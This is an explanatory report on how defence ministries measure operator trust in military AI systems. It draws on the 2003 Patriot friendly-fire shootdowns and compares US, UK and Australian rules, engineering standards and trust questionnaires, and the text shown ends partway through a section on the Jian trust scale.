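# Measuring trust in military AI: why defence acquisition has no tested standard

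## What does it mean to measure trust in a military AI system?

Measuring trust in a military AI system means finding out how far its users believe they can depend on it, and whether that belief matches how dependable the system is. These systems are weapons, vehicles, sensors and software tools in which an AI component affects what the whole system does. Defence ministries say that operators must be able to trust such systems, yet no established standard exists for testing or measuring that trust before a ministry buys a system and issues it to troops. The problem predates today's AI and was already visible in 2003 in Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Patriot's computer sorts radar tracks by type and can launch interceptors by itself.

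### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it descended towards its base. Both crew members died. On 2 April another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. But Patriot did well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, its main target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed nine such engagements and judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success.

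The crew that fired on the Tornado were watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on their display marked a track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming towards them. They sent an IFF query ("identification friend or foe", a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer) and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles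 covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it came in to land.

Patriot crews had learned to fire early and to trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules.

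The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft changed course. It is unclear how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence estimates about one minute. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). A sceptical crew can question a track if they have a minute, but with ten seconds almost everything depends on choices that designers and commanders made long before.

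According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the F/A-18 case went differently. After the first shootdown, commanders put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare. Because his batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, however, reported that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public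 summary did not say which.

Years of testing had found the fault but had not prevented this. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the errors, and the warnings did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, and no test checked whether they could. The specialists who assessed the human side of Patriot mostly examined controls and displays and collected opinions by questionnaire, even as the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it.

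The tests were also thin where it counted. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction to the subject for military testers, describe a few intercept tests against aircraft before the war, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war brought some 41,000 coalition sorties. Even a spotless test record would have proved little at that scale: three hundred trials without an error are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of about 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of 41,000 is 410. (The sum is only illustrative, since a sortie is not a trial. The Defense Science Board thought the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units ran into the millions.)

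### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system in an uncertain or risky situation. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust for a given task under given conditions. Reliance is a person's use of the system, or action on its output, when they have a choice. Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness in the conditions at hand, while overtrust exceeds it and undertrust falls short of it.

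Patriot's trustworthiness in 2003 depended on the task. It was high for intercepting ballistic missiles and much lower for telling a descending jet from an anti-radiation missile, at a time when friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Razin and Alexander argue that confidence from the earlier successes contributed to both shootdowns. If so, Patriot's success at intercepting missiles had led crews to trust it too much to identify them.

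Asking people whether they trust a system and observing whether they rely on it are also separate measurements, because people can rely on a system without trusting it or without intending to. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case relied on the automatic mode unintentionally, because he did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would trigger. Asking how much he trusted Patriot would not have revealed that. Razin and Alexander cite experiments which suggest that people in stressful emergencies will follow a robot they do not trust, and they note that an overloaded operator may rely on a system because they have no capacity left to check it.

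Trustworthiness also depends on the people who use the system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and that its intended users will dependably use it correctly. Under that last condition, a system that its crews predictably misuse is not trustworthy even if its radar works well, so a tester cannot establish trustworthiness from the equipment alone.

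A measure should assess the fit between trust and trustworthiness, which requires evidence about both under the same conditions. If the Army had surveyed Patriot crews in February 2003 and set high trust as the pass mark, the crews would very likely have passed, yet the general who later asked for Hawley's review complained of their "absolute trust in automation". Razin and Alexander warn against designing systems to maximise trust for this reason, and add that vendors have an interest in doing so. Low trust is no safer as a goal. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley gives the example of a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive together that operators who hold the automation back will be overwhelmed. The same degree of trust could be right in that attack and wrong on a quiet night full of returning aircraft.

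Better calibration is less certain to have saved the aircraft than the case's fame suggests. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was firing doctrine and training. It also found that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board put the poor performance of IFF first among the shortfalls and the lack of a shared air picture second. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives automation more weight, judging that automation and its speed were likely enough to cause the Tornado loss, though other systems might have prevented it had they worked. Overtrust is best read as one of several causes, and nobody had measured it.

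Patriot's computer applied criteria that engineers had written, whereas many current systems learn theirs from data. Razin and Alexander expect this to make calibration harder. Such systems do not generalise from examples as people do, so operators struggle to predict where the systems will fail. Their performance can also drift or improve after testing ends.

### Whose trust?

Tate objects to treating trust in AI as a single thing, because different people need it for different decisions. Operators decide whether to act on the system's output, and the ministry wants them to rely on it appropriately. A commander, or the official who approves a purchase, needs what Tate calls assurance, which is enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Testers need to see more of the system's workings than operators do. They also need enough time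 with the system and its crew to compare how much operators trust it with how much trust it deserves.

The public wants to believe that a system serves national security within acceptable ethical limits, and the evidence that persuades it may be useless to a regulator. Tate gives an example from civil aviation. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight.

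What follows is mainly about the operator's trust, because it most directly affects how a crew uses a system and because testers can observe it. The other kinds of trust still matter because they can affect the operator's. Patriot crews, for example, trusted their system partly because the Army around them did.

### The path from requirement to fielding

A ministry buys a weapon through a series of decisions, often over many years. An armed service first writes a requirement, which sets out what it needs the system to do and how well. A contract then commits a company to build it. In developmental testing, which takes place during design and development, testers look for faults and check the system against its specification. Later, in operational testing, representative military users work with the system under realistic mission conditions, and testers judge whether it is effective and suitable.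 In the fielding decision that follows, senior officials may issue the system to units, restrict its use or send it back. The system is then updated, which for software can happen frequently.

A trust measure has the most influence when it is written into the requirement, although at that stage there is nothing to measure yet. DOT&E (2005), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said in its annual report that it assesses systems using requirements and criteria generated by the armed services, including "Key Performance Parameters", the values that matter most. If the requirement sets no value for operator trust or reliance, a tester working on that basis can report overtrust but has no agreed threshold for failing the system. The contract also matters, because testers need records of what the system recommended and what the operator then did in order to compare reliance with performance,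 and a company may not build in that recording unless it is paid to.

Measuring trust during developmental testing could still change the design. Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* that developers often have to find out by trial and error, with prototypes and skilled users, whether people and automation work well together. In his experience, Pentagon programmes make this difficult because most serious evaluation waits for formal tests just before a milestone review, when the design is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to change it.

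Operational testing offers the first chance to observe a trained crew and a near-final system together on a mission. It is also the natural source of evidence for the fielding decision, which can include requiring more training or narrowing the permitted use. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This restriction on reliance came after three deaths, and measuring trust earlier might have supported a more precise one.

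Trust needs to be reassessed after each update, because trust that fitted the old version may not fit the new one. After the war, the Army tested a Patriot software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test, and that the Army's evaluators concluded that the upgrade demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. These findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. Programme managers had to produce a "get well" plan for faults in equipment, but the evaluator had no authority to make the training commands fix the training.

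### What a tested measure needs

For a measure to carry weight along this path, and to serve as a standard that different programmes can share, it needs five things.

1. A defined construct, meaning a statement of exactly what it measures. Razin and Alexander report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. They also separate trust in a system's competence from trust that it will keep to norms and laws, and from trust that it supports the user's goals. A Patriot measure would have had to specify the task too, since trust in interception and trust in classification are different beliefs.

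2. Evidence of reliability and validity. Reliability here means consistency: the instrument gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. An instrument can have the first without the second. Crews might rate their trust in the same way every week while the ratings reflect loyalty to their unit, or general optimism about technology. This applies to questionnaires, the commonest tool, and equally to measures of behaviour or physiology.

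3. A repeatable procedure. It has to fix when the measurement takes place, how much experience with the system people have by then, which scenarios they face and how testers score the results. Trust changes with use, so a rating after an hour's demonstration and one after a month of exercises are not comparable. If two test teams follow the procedure with similar crews, they should reach similar answers.

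4. Representative users, trained to the level that units in the field will have. Hawley describes how poorly prepared test crews spoil a result: nobody can tell whether it reflects the system, the crew's proficiency or some mixture. A hand-picked crew of experts creates the opposite problem, because it may catch errors that an ordinary crew would miss.

5. An acceptance threshold or a decision rule. A threshold is a value, fixed before the test, that the system must reach to pass. A decision rule says what follows from a given result, for example further training, a restriction on use or a redesign, and who has to act on it. A minimum trust score will not do for either, since the Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have cleared it. The value has to describe how well trust or reliance matches the system's performance, including on the occasions when the system is wrong.

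## What do defence rules and standards ask for today?

American and allied rules treat operators' trust as a goal for programmes, and since December 2024 one binding Pentagon manual has instructed testers to look for it. No binding rule discussed here specifies how to measure trust or what result a system must reach.

Carnegie Mellon University stated this gap most plainly in April 2024, when it wrote in *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* that there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems". It was announcing a research centre that its Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office had launched in 2023, partly to develop such standards. The university had an interest in reporting a gap it was being paid to fill, but its partner, the Pentagon, was well placed to know whether it already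 had a standard.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, listed shortcomings in the service's testing of AI. These included an undeveloped workforce of AI testers and too little emphasis on human-systems integration (designing and testing a system together with the people, training and procedures it depends on). The committee thought the whole federal government faced similar difficulties in setting up AI test processes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". Neither source is about trust in particular, but a department without settled methods for testing AI is unlikely to have one for testing whether people trust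 it appropriately.

Carnegie Mellon's claim is also limited to standards and to calibrated trust. Questionnaires that measure trust alone exist, and the Pentagon has collected some of them. So for each document, it matters whether it is binding, what it contains about trust, and whether it names a measure or a threshold.

### Trust as a policy goal

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of them is about what operators believe. The closest is "traceable", under which relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

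Trust became part of the policy in May 2021, when the deputy defence secretary set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including "warfighter trust". This trust was to come from education and training, and from a testing framework that combined real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. The implementation pathway of June 2022 set the goal that operators should be familiar and proficient enough with the technology to have justified confidence in it. The pathway also presents trust as the end state that the department reaches by implementing the principles as a whole.

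"Justified confidence" is close to calibrated trust, so the aim is sound, but there is a problem with the evidence that the tenet lists. An algorithm's confidence is its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. If a classifier reports 95 per cent confidence on a set of images and is right on 70 per cent of them, showing operators that figure will make their trust less well calibrated. User feedback shows what operators think, but not whether they are correct. A tester would have to compare the two with the system's actual performance, which the tenet does not provide for. Both documents direct Pentagon offices to build things, but neither sets a test for an individual programme to pass.

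End-user buy-in is only worth having if the system works, but people who see trust as the end state of doing everything else properly can easily start treating more trust as better. The National Academies committee discusses trust, justified confidence, assurance and trustworthiness together in its chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, and its introduction presents them as instrumental in "gaining end-user buy-in".

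The main American rule on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, is more practical and binds the whole department. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic, and training must cover what the autonomy can and cannot do.

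All of this should help operators calibrate their trust, but the directive sets no test of whether it does. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or saturation attacks, which is close to what Patriot does in automatic mode. Weapons like Patriot, which was involved in the best-known case of overtrust, can therefore avoid the review at which a senior official might have asked about overtrust.

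### The manual for operational testing

The most specific binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, put it into effect on 9 December 2024. On the same day it issued the parent document, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing of military systems in general. The manual applies to every component of the department and every route for buying such systems. DOT&E reviews and approves any exceptions for programmes on its oversight list.

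The manual requires the agencies that run operational tests to evaluate "human-machine integration" as part of judging whether a system is effective and suitable. The evaluation covers eight topics, including usability, workload and the instructions users receive. The topic closest to trust is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which includes the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions.

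That wording is weak. It treats confidence as either present or absent, implies that the system could also have confidence in the user, and does not address whether the confidence is deserved. A test agency could comply by asking ten operators whether they had confidence in the system and reporting that nine did.

Two other topics on the list are more useful. One is how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope (the range of conditions in which its designers expect it to perform), including when it leaves that envelope. The other is whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. To assess these properly, an evaluator would have crews work with a system that sometimes fails and count how many of the failures they caught. For Patriot, that would have meant showing false missile tracks to ordinary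 crews. Such a test would come close to measuring whether crews' reliance on the system matches its performance. But the manual does not specify the number of failures, the number of crews or the share of failures they should catch, so one agency could stage three failures and another thirty, and their results would not be comparable.

The manual is much more exact about the AI model, meaning the component that turns inputs into outputs. Every test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. The glossary explains how to calculate them, so two test teams with the same data will get the same results. Precision is the share of the model's positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all real positives that it finds. Suppose 120 missiles are in the air, and a classifier labels 100 tracks as missiles, of which 90 are missiles. Its precision is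 90 per cent (90 of 100) and its recall is 75 per cent (90 of 120).

To cover the people who use the model, the test strategy must include a plan for evaluating "human-machine teaming", but the programme decides what the plan contains. The glossary has no entry for trust, confidence or reliance. The manual does use related words to describe the "trusted agent" who helps to maintain the test data, the data themselves, and the harm an adversary can do by deceiving an AI system.

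The manual reasonably sets no universal threshold for trust or accuracy, because the accuracy that suffices for sorting supply requests would be disastrous in a missile battery. Each programme's requirement sets a value for accuracy, and developers retrain the model until it reaches that value. Programmes cannot yet do the same for trust because there is no agreed quantity for which a requirement could set a value.

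The manual can rely on only one of the five things a measure needs, representative users. That requirement comes from US law, which defines operational testing as testing for use by typical military users.

The manual does allow a programme to do better. Testing must continue after fielding, and the test strategy must identify which measures testers must re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. User confidence could be one of them, which would meet the need to reassess trust after an update. But the manual's examples of change are new sensors, new data and new data feeds, so a programme that follows them will recheck the model without reassessing the crew's confidence in it.

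Its contract provisions have a similar emphasis. Testers are to work with the programme manager to secure access to training data, models, training methods and safety documentation. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention records of the system's recommendations and operators' responses, which would show how operators rely on the system.

The manual also provides for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators. These might show, for example, how hard operators are working or where their attention is. The stated purpose of the assessments is to inform the system's development, not to decide whether it passes.

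Finally, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI. DOT&E plans to extend it to these once their test procedures have matured. The manual therefore does not cover a language model that drafts intelligence summaries for a commander. Such a model can be fluent when it is wrong, so the commander's trust matters at least as much as it does with an image classifier.

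### Guidance on how to measure trust

The manual leaves much of the testing method to guidance. It makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, responsible for issuing methodologies and best practices. Testers can use these documents, but none of them can require a programme to reach a particular result.

DOT&E had already issued guidance on testing human-system interaction in September 2019, and the Department of Defense's *T&E Memoranda* still listed it as current in November 2025. A repository of validated survey scales followed in 2020. These are questionnaires on matters such as workload, usability and trust that researchers had already checked on samples of users. The repository includes the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a short questionnaire about how well people understand a system and how well they think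 it performs.

The repository is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an official trust measure. It saves testers from writing their own surveys, which are hard to interpret and impossible to compare. But testers are not required to use its scales, and the scales do not come with a score that a system should reach. Such a score would not be enough anyway, because TOAST measures only the user's trust in a system.

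CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, went further in 2024 with four testing frameworks, which it described that May as "aimed at building trust in AI-enabled systems" (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, human-systems integration, the integration of AI with the rest of the system, and operational testing. The human-systems integration framework, dated April 2024, the same month as Carnegie Mellon's statement, is the most relevant. CDAO describes it as non-binding and acknowledges that several of the concepts it wants testers to assess still need new scales.

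In February 2025 the developmental testing office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. It uses the term "calibrated trust", which is an advance on "the existence of confidence". The office's director, Christopher Collins, writes in the summary that testing in areas such as human-systems integration and calibrated trust will be critical to avoid costly rework. The guidebook builds on CDAO's frameworks and includes a table of recommended actions for testing human-systems concepts.

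The office describes the guidebook as consensus-based guidance in an early edition that will probably need updating. A programme manager who is short of time can set it aside, even though it names the right concept. The operational testing manual is compulsory but uses a vaguer one.

The guidebook does not focus on systems whose only AI is "procedural", meaning that people wrote the rules, because testers can treat such AI as "just software" and use ordinary software testing. That reasoning is defensible for the software but much less so for the people who use it, since an operator looking at a symbol on a screen may not know whether hand-written rules or a trained model produced it. The Patriot of 2003, with its hand-written criteria, would fall outside the guidebook's focus. General rules on human-systems integration still cover these older kinds of automation, but the main one, DoD Instruction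 5000.95 of 2022, does not include trust among its domains, which include human factors engineering, manpower and training.

A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), followed in September and covers developmental testing of autonomous systems. Like the first, it is guidance, and it lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies testers must work within.

### Engineering and safety standards

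Defence engineers have standards with firm criteria, and a contract can make them compulsory. The two closest to measuring trust in AI are MIL-STD-1472, on human engineering, and MIL-STD-882, on system safety.

MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria for features such as controls, displays, alarms and workspaces. An inspector can check a console against these criteria. A good display can help an operator notice that the system is wrong, so the standard affects trust indirectly, but it sets no acceptable level of trust or reliance. Patriot's human-factors specialists also worked mostly on these kinds of design features.

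MIL-STD-882 is more instructive because it has a proper decision rule. Under the current E version, engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the possible accident, from negligible to catastrophic, and by its probability. The two grades together give a risk level, and higher levels require a more senior official to accept the risk. No trust measure in defence has a similar rule that sets out in advance what follows from a bad result.

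The standard also shows why operator trust matters to safety engineers, whether or not they measure it. The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, so engineers grade software by how much control it has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone could intervene is in the highest category and gets the most rigorous checking, while software that only informs a person's decision is in a lower one. In effect, the operator counts as a safeguard, so the software may need less scrutiny. But the grading does not depend on evidence that operators will question its output. If they trust the software too much, or have ten seconds to decide, the safeguard is weaker than the grade implies.

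Civilian standards come closer to measuring trust than military ones do. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, included trust in their 2011 model of software quality (ISO/IEC 25010). They placed it under user satisfaction, beside comfort and pleasure, and defined it as the user's confidence that a product will behave as intended. A 2016 companion standard, ISO/IEC 25022, lists user trust among the things to measure by questionnaire. So at least one standard does mention measuring trust, but this does not contradict Carnegie Mellon, because a satisfaction score does not compare users' trust with how the product performs. High trust and satisfied customers may be all that the owner of a shopping website wants to know about, but assessing trust in a missile battery requires that comparison.

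ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report from 2020, surveys what makes AI trustworthy, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The ISO/IEC documents written for AI mostly cover subjects other than measuring trust, and a company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone having watched an operator use its product.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as validity, safety, security and explainability, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A separate NIST draft from 2021 did address the user, modelling trust as a product of the person's own disposition and how trustworthy they perceive the system to be. It was a proposal for research and did not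 give testers a procedure.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a binding directive that requires the ministry's organisations to assess the ethical risks of their AI projects, put named senior people in charge of responsible use, and gather evidence that a system is dependable throughout its life.

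JSP 936 uses the word "dependable", which makes the system the object of the evidence, so it is mainly about trustworthiness as this report uses the term. The operator appears chiefly through the ministry's earlier principle of "understanding", which requires the relevant people to appropriately understand an AI-enabled system and its outputs. This avoids the American habit of making trust a goal in itself, and gives a British team less reason to seek high trust scores. But a crew can still rely on a system outside the known limits within which it is dependable, and JSP 936, like the American approach, sets no level of operator trust or reliance that would expose this.

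The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, published the country's best-known document, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, in 2021. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and is a research report, not policy. Trust is one of its five "facets", alongside responsibility, governance, law and traceability. It includes a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a plan in which the contractor explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements.

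The Australian plan would be a natural place for a trust measure, since the contractor delivers the plan and the department can review it, but the method does not provide one. A project team can record that it has considered trust, and how convincing that record is depends on the team.

### Has a standard appeared since April 2024?

The table sets the documents side by side. "Contractual" means that a standard binds a company when its contract includes it.

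| Document | Force | What it contains about trust | Threshold for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binding | Understandable interfaces, training on limits | None |
| Responsible AI tenets (2021) and pathway (2022) | Direction to Pentagon offices | "Warfighter trust" and justified confidence as goals | None |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding | Existence of user confidence; ability to spot unexpected behaviour | None |
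| DOT&E scale repository (2020) | Optional | Trust questionnaires, including TOAST | None |
| CDAO human-systems framework (2024) | Non-binding | Concepts to test, several still needing scales | Cannot impose one |
| Developmental testing guidebook (February 2025) | Guidance | Testing of calibrated trust as critical | Cannot impose one |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Contractual | Design criteria for the interface | None |
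| MIL-STD-882 | Contractual | Operator as an assumed safeguard | None (has risk levels for hazards) |
| ISO/IEC 25022 (2016) | Voluntary | User trust by questionnaire | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | Characteristics of trustworthy systems | None |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding in the UK | Dependability, user understanding | None |
| Australia's ethical AI method (2021) | Research report | Trust as one of five facets | None |

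Three of these documents came out after Carnegie Mellon's statement, so they were the most likely places for a new standard to appear. In December 2024, DOT&E had the authority to name a trust measure but asked only that confidence exist. The British directive of the previous month focuses on the system. In February 2025, the developmental testers wrote that testing calibrated trust would be critical, in a guidebook they expected to revise.

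The absence of a tested standard for measuring trust in military AI is well supported up to early 2025 and probable, though not proven, since then. In November 2025 the Pentagon's list of testing memoranda had no title containing "trust" or "AI", but a standard need not be a memorandum. One of the armed services could have adopted a measure for its own programmes, a classified programme could have one that outsiders cannot see, or a standards body could have published one during 2026.

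## How do researchers measure trust, and how good are the measures?

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, by watching what they do with a system, or by recording signals from their bodies. Asking is the most common method. A good questionnaire can detect that people think less of a system after it has performed badly, which is useful to testers. There is much less evidence that a person's score predicts whether they will rely on the system, and an experiment for the Pentagon's operational testing office found no relationship between scores and reliance.

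### Surveys, behaviour and physiology

In a trust survey, people rate statements such as "I am confident in the system", usually from 1 to 7. The researcher reverses the ratings of negative statements, so that a 7 for "The system is deceptive" counts as a 1, then averages the ratings into a score. Razin and Alexander point out that surveys cover only what people are aware of. An operator who has gradually stopped checking the display may not realise it, or may prefer not to tell a tester, especially if the commander likes the system.

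Timing is also a problem, because operators cannot fill in a long form during an engagement. Razin and Alexander recommend short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after it, or between missions. They warn that too many questions tire people and lower the quality of their answers.

For behavioural measures, researchers log what people do, such as whether they accept a recommendation, how long they wait before taking over, or how often they look at the raw data. The score is often a proportion, such as the percentage of recommendations an operator accepts, which does not depend on the operator's honesty or self-knowledge.

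Observing that people rely on a system does not show why they do. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, gives two reasons why people rely on systems they do not trust. They may be bored with the task or find it too strenuous to do alone. A soldier may also have orders to use the system. An operator who would have made the same decision anyway has agreed with the system without relying on it. Researchers can rule out that last explanation by having people decide before they see the recommendation and then counting how often they change their minds, but this adds a step that a real crew may not have time for.

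Two operators could accept bad recommendations at the same rate for different reasons and need different remedies. An operator who trusts the system too much needs to see more of its failures in training, while one who is overloaded needs less work or another crew member.

Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating), eye movements and brain activity. None of these measures trust directly, so researchers have to find patterns in the signals that go with high or low trust. To do that, they need separate evidence of how much each person trusted the system, often from a survey, and the survey's faults can carry over into the physiological score. The signals also change for reasons other than trust. An operator's heart may race because they fear an incoming missile rather than because they doubt the radar, and an operator who rarely looks at the raw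 radar tracks may trust the system's classification of them or may be too busy to check.

These signals are attractive because a tester can record them continuously without interrupting anyone. Razin and Alexander say that researchers are still working out how to measure trust from physiology, and they recommend combining all three kinds of measure. If a crew reports high trust but rechecks every output, the tester can investigate the mismatch, though the measures alone do not explain it.

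Measurement is a small part of research on trust in AI. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 329 papers and counted only 17 under evaluating and measuring trust or certifying trustworthiness, compared with 53 under explainability and transparency.

### More than 60 surveys of uneven quality

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed surveys of trust in automation, robots and computers, which vary widely in reliability, validity and ease of use. They divide the surveys into single-factor and multi-factor scales. A factor is a group of questions that people tend to answer alike, and factor analysis is the statistical method for finding these groups. For example, if people who call a system dependable nearly always call it reliable too, however familiar they say they are with it, then "dependable" and "reliable" probably belong to one factor that does not include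 "familiar".

A single-factor scale gives one score for how much someone trusts a system. A multi-factor scale gives several, which can help explain why they do or don't trust it. The Multidimensional Measure of Trust, for example, defines trust partly as expecting good performance and partly as expecting moral qualities such as honesty. This distinction would be useful to a weapons tester. Operators may give a targeting aid a low score because they think it is inaccurate or because they think it will ignore the rules of engagement, and engineers would have to fix different things in each case.

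Some researchers built and documented their scales much more carefully than others. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that covers scales for human-robot interaction, has expert reviewers check published scales against 13 questions, including whether the researchers defined what they were measuring and tested the scale's validity. In *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the reviewers gave a ten-item survey for factory workers 85 per cent. In *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), they gave an early version of that measure 62 per cent. A scale with a high rating may still be unsuitable for defence. One of the two main factors in the factory survey is the robot's physical attributes, which a program that classifies radar tracks does not have.

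### The Jian scale

The most widely used trust survey began as work for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues described that work in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). They wanted to base the survey's questions on evidence because earlier questionnaires had come from researchers' own theories of trust. Most later work cites the 2000 journal version.

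The researchers began with 138 words, and seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each had to do with trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust, which supplied more words. Then 120 students rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 students each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. A cluster analysis grouped the words by similarity, and the researchers wrote a statement for each of twelve clusters. "Sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". "The system is reliable" came from a cluster that contained "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love".

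The scale has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Only ten of the 30 students in the last study compared the words with automated systems in mind, while the others thought of trust between people or trust in general. None of the participants rated a system they had used. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) adds that the students rated words, whereas the finished survey consists of statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements before publication.

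Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and described a way to validate it, which was to make a system perform worse and see whether people's use of it fell along with their trust ratings. This is still a good test because it compares the survey with behaviour while the experimenter controls how trustworthy the system is.

Later researchers mostly examined the scale's internal structure instead. Jian and colleagues had found that words with high ratings for trust had low ratings for distrust, with a correlation of −0.95. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) They concluded from these word ratings that trust and distrust were opposites and that one score could cover both. But when 60 students in a 2008 experiment used the scale to rate an automated aid they had worked with, their answers fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust.

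*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) found the same two factors in data closer to military use. It pooled six US Army Research Laboratory studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to identify targets in a simulated environment. The analysis covered 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people.

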